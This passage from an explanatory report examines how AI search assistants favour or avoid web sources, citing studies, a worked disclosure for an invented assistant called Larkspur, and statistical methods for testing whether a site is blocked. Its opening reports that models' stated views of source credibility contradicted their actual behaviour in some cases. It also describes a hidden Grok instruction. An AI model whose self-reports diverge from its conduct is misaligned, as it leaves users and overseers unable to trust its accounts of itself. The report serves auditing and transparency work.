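A provider can't identify these preferences just by asking the model. Schuster and colleagues compared models' answers about the credibility of different sources with their behavior when facts conflicted. In 38 of 195 cases, the answers and the behavior showed significant preferences in opposite directions.

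#### How much the source can outweigh the content

Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments closest to ordinary use, in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers to 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and let the models search the web. To separate the effect of the website from that of the item, they compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position.

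All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. Across the four most common sites in each category, 110 of the 144 model-site pairs showed a significant preference. The median effect was 15 percentage points for favoured sites and 18 against avoided ones.

The team also compared items when one met one requirement fewer than the other. These are the median rates at which a model chose the worse item, counting only cases where it chose exactly one of the two:

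| Where the items came from | Worse item chosen |
|---|---|
| Worse item from a favoured site, better item from a disfavoured one | 68% |
| Both from sites the model neither favoured nor avoided | 19% |
| Worse item from a disfavoured site, better item from a favoured one | 2% |

The team used an AI model to decide which requirements each item met, based on its title and a short extract, so some of the "worse" items may have had advantages that the comparison missed. A shopper might also reasonably pay more to buy from a more reliable shop. But the team then swapped the web addresses on pairs of products without changing the descriptions. Models chose the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried a favoured shop's address, so the address itself affected their choices.

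Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise by accident, without anyone telling a model to prefer a shop. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request. In training, one shop in each pair had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, when the products were equally good, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time. When each shop had the better product half the time in training, the models showed almost no preference.

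None of these teams tested a consumer assistant answering medical questions, so the effects may differ in size for questions about sertraline. Their work does show that a provider can measure a learned source preference even though it has no written rule to publish. The provider could take 2,000 short health texts, switch the names of the sources and report how often the assistant preferred the text under each name. Unlike a list of rules, the result would include the effects of training.

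The same kind of test can show what an instruction does. When Song and colleagues told five models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, the models' choices changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced their preference for its rival by 7 to 23 points. Both instructions were clear, but a reader could not have guessed from the wording that only the second would have a large effect. A provider that publishes its instructions should therefore publish their measured effects too.

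### Rules the provider doesn't have

A provider that rents a search index may never have seen its supplier's ranking rules. Wan and colleagues dealt with a similar difficulty in their own index, which gives companies points for disclosure. A company that trains its model on another firm's computers may not know how much energy the training used. It still earns the point if it says that it doesn't have the figure and names the firm it depends on for it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the company can generally earn the point by clearly saying so.

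The same rule would let an assistant's provider be accurate about a supplier such as Bing or Brave. The provider could name the supplier and say that it doesn't know how the supplier ranks results. It would still know what happened on its own side, such as what share of results came from each supplier and how many it removed before passing the rest to the model. A publisher missing from the answers could then at least work out which company to ask.

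This would also let providers avoid disclosing a supplier's rules by choosing not to learn them. Customers and regulators could discourage this by expecting a provider to ask for basic information when it signs a contract, including whether the supplier sells better positions in its results.

Even an accurate description may apply only to some users, and only for a short time. ChatGPT's mix of search pipelines differs between free and paid accounts, so a single figure for "ChatGPT" would be wrong for most of its users. The mix can also change quickly. In the summer of 2026, Mohanadasan saw one supplier's label disappear from his own results and another return within ten days.

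Providers could publish the information that changes often separately from the rest. The reasons for excluding a site might stay the same for years, so they belong in a main text that people can criticise. Figures for suppliers and lists need a date and a separate entry for each type of account. If a figure varies a lot, a range is more accurate than an average.

### A sample disclosure

The following is a short disclosure for an invented assistant called Larkspur. All of its details are invented too.

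| Field | Larkspur's entry | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Free and paid accounts in the UK, November 2026. Business accounts have a separate document. | Partly, by using several accounts |
| Suppliers | Larkspur's own index supplied 62% of retrieved pages and Northgate Search supplied 38%. Larkspur has not seen Northgate's ranking rules. | Partly, by comparing results with Northgate's public search engine |
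| Exclusions | 4,180 sites: 3,900 for spam or malware, 212 for legal reasons and 68 for repeatedly inventing news. | Not the totals, but an outsider can look for a particular site in answers |
| Special lists | 46 health bodies get extra weight on medicines and 210 election offices on voting. There are no other topic lists. | Partly. A strong preference would show, but a short or weak list might not |
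| Commercial ties | Larkspur pays 31 named publishers to display their articles. Contracts do not affect ranking. | Partly, by comparing these publishers with similar ones across several assistants |
| Instructions to the model | The full text of its search instructions, with the measured effect of each one on the sites cited. | The effects can be tested if Larkspur lets others run the model without an instruction |
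| Learned preferences | With identical health texts, the model chose the one labelled as a national health service over a commercial site 71% of the time. | Yes, if Larkspur publishes the texts and gives access to the same model |
| Change log | 12 November: added nine bodies to the medicines list. 19 November: changed the supplier for news. | Partly. Large changes should show in repeated tests |
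| Appeals | 340 received and 52 upheld, with a median wait of nine days. | An owner can test the process but not the totals |

A maternity charity could learn from this that, if it isn't among the 46 health bodies, Larkspur may rank it lower on medicines without having blocked it. It could also learn that the change of news supplier on 19 November is unlikely to explain a fall in visitors that began on the 12th, but that the additions to the medicines list might. The charity still wouldn't know for certain whether it was on either list, so the appeals process should let owners ask about their own sites and get a direct answer.

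Entries that say something doesn't exist are the hardest to test. "There are no other topic lists" would be false if an engineer had once written a rule for vaccines and forgotten to record it. Outsiders could test thousands of questions without happening to ask about vaccines. An inspector who could search Larkspur's code and settings would have a much better chance of finding the rule.

The entries for exclusions and special lists would also not cover a rule like Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, because it named no sites. Publishing the full instructions would reveal the rule, but only if the published copy matched the instructions in use.

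Larkspur could make it harder to publish one version and run another. With each entry in the change log, it could publish a digital fingerprint of its confidential files, a short code calculated from their contents. Changing even one character in a file would change the code. The public could not recover the blocklist from a properly made fingerprint. But an inspector who asked in March for November's list could check that the file Larkspur handed over matched the fingerprint published at the time. The inspector would still need other evidence that the assistant had been using that file.

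### Testing whether a site is blocked

Suppose Larkspur tells the owner of a supplement shop that it has blocked the shop's website. A researcher asks 1,000 questions to which the site might be relevant, and the site appears in none of the answers. This result puts an upper limit on how often the site could be appearing.

Let p be the true share of such answers in which the site appears. If the answers are independent, the chance of seeing it in none of them is

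(1 − p)^1000.

If the site's true rate of appearance were 0.3%, the chance of it being absent from all 1,000 answers would be 0.997^1000, or just under 5%. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so 300 answers without the site would put the rate below about 1%.

This doesn't prove that the site is blocked. If Larkspur answers a million such questions a day, a rate just under 0.3% would still put the site in nearly 3,000 answers. Many sites that nobody has blocked would also fail to appear. A small charity's site, for example, might be relevant to only one question in 5,000, so its absence from 1,000 answers would be almost no evidence of blocking.

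The choice of questions therefore matters more than the number. The researcher should use questions that the site answers well, and check that similar sites appear in some of the answers. Running the same questions through an ordinary search engine also helps. If the shop's site is often among the top results there but never appears in Larkspur's answers, a block is much more likely. The limit of 0.3% also applies only to questions like those in the sample, so a researcher can't use a test about supplements in pregnancy to judge how Larkspur answers questions about bodybuilding.

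Researchers can easily mistake repeated answers for independent ones. Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers, but the ten answers to one question may be nearly the same. In the worst case, the researcher has only 100 observations, and the limit rises to about 3%. Asking 1,000 different questions once each, in new conversations with memory turned off, is better. If the document covers several types of account, each type needs its own test.

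The researcher also has to decide what counts as appearing. To test a block on retrieval, they need a complete list of the pages the assistant found, not just the ones it cited.

Disproving a claimed block takes much less work. In one developer's tests, OpenAI's domain filter let blocked sites through about 6% of the time. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of catching at least one failure. A single answer that used the supplement shop's page would show that Larkspur's block had failed for that account that day. The researcher could then send Larkspur a copy of the answer and ask why.
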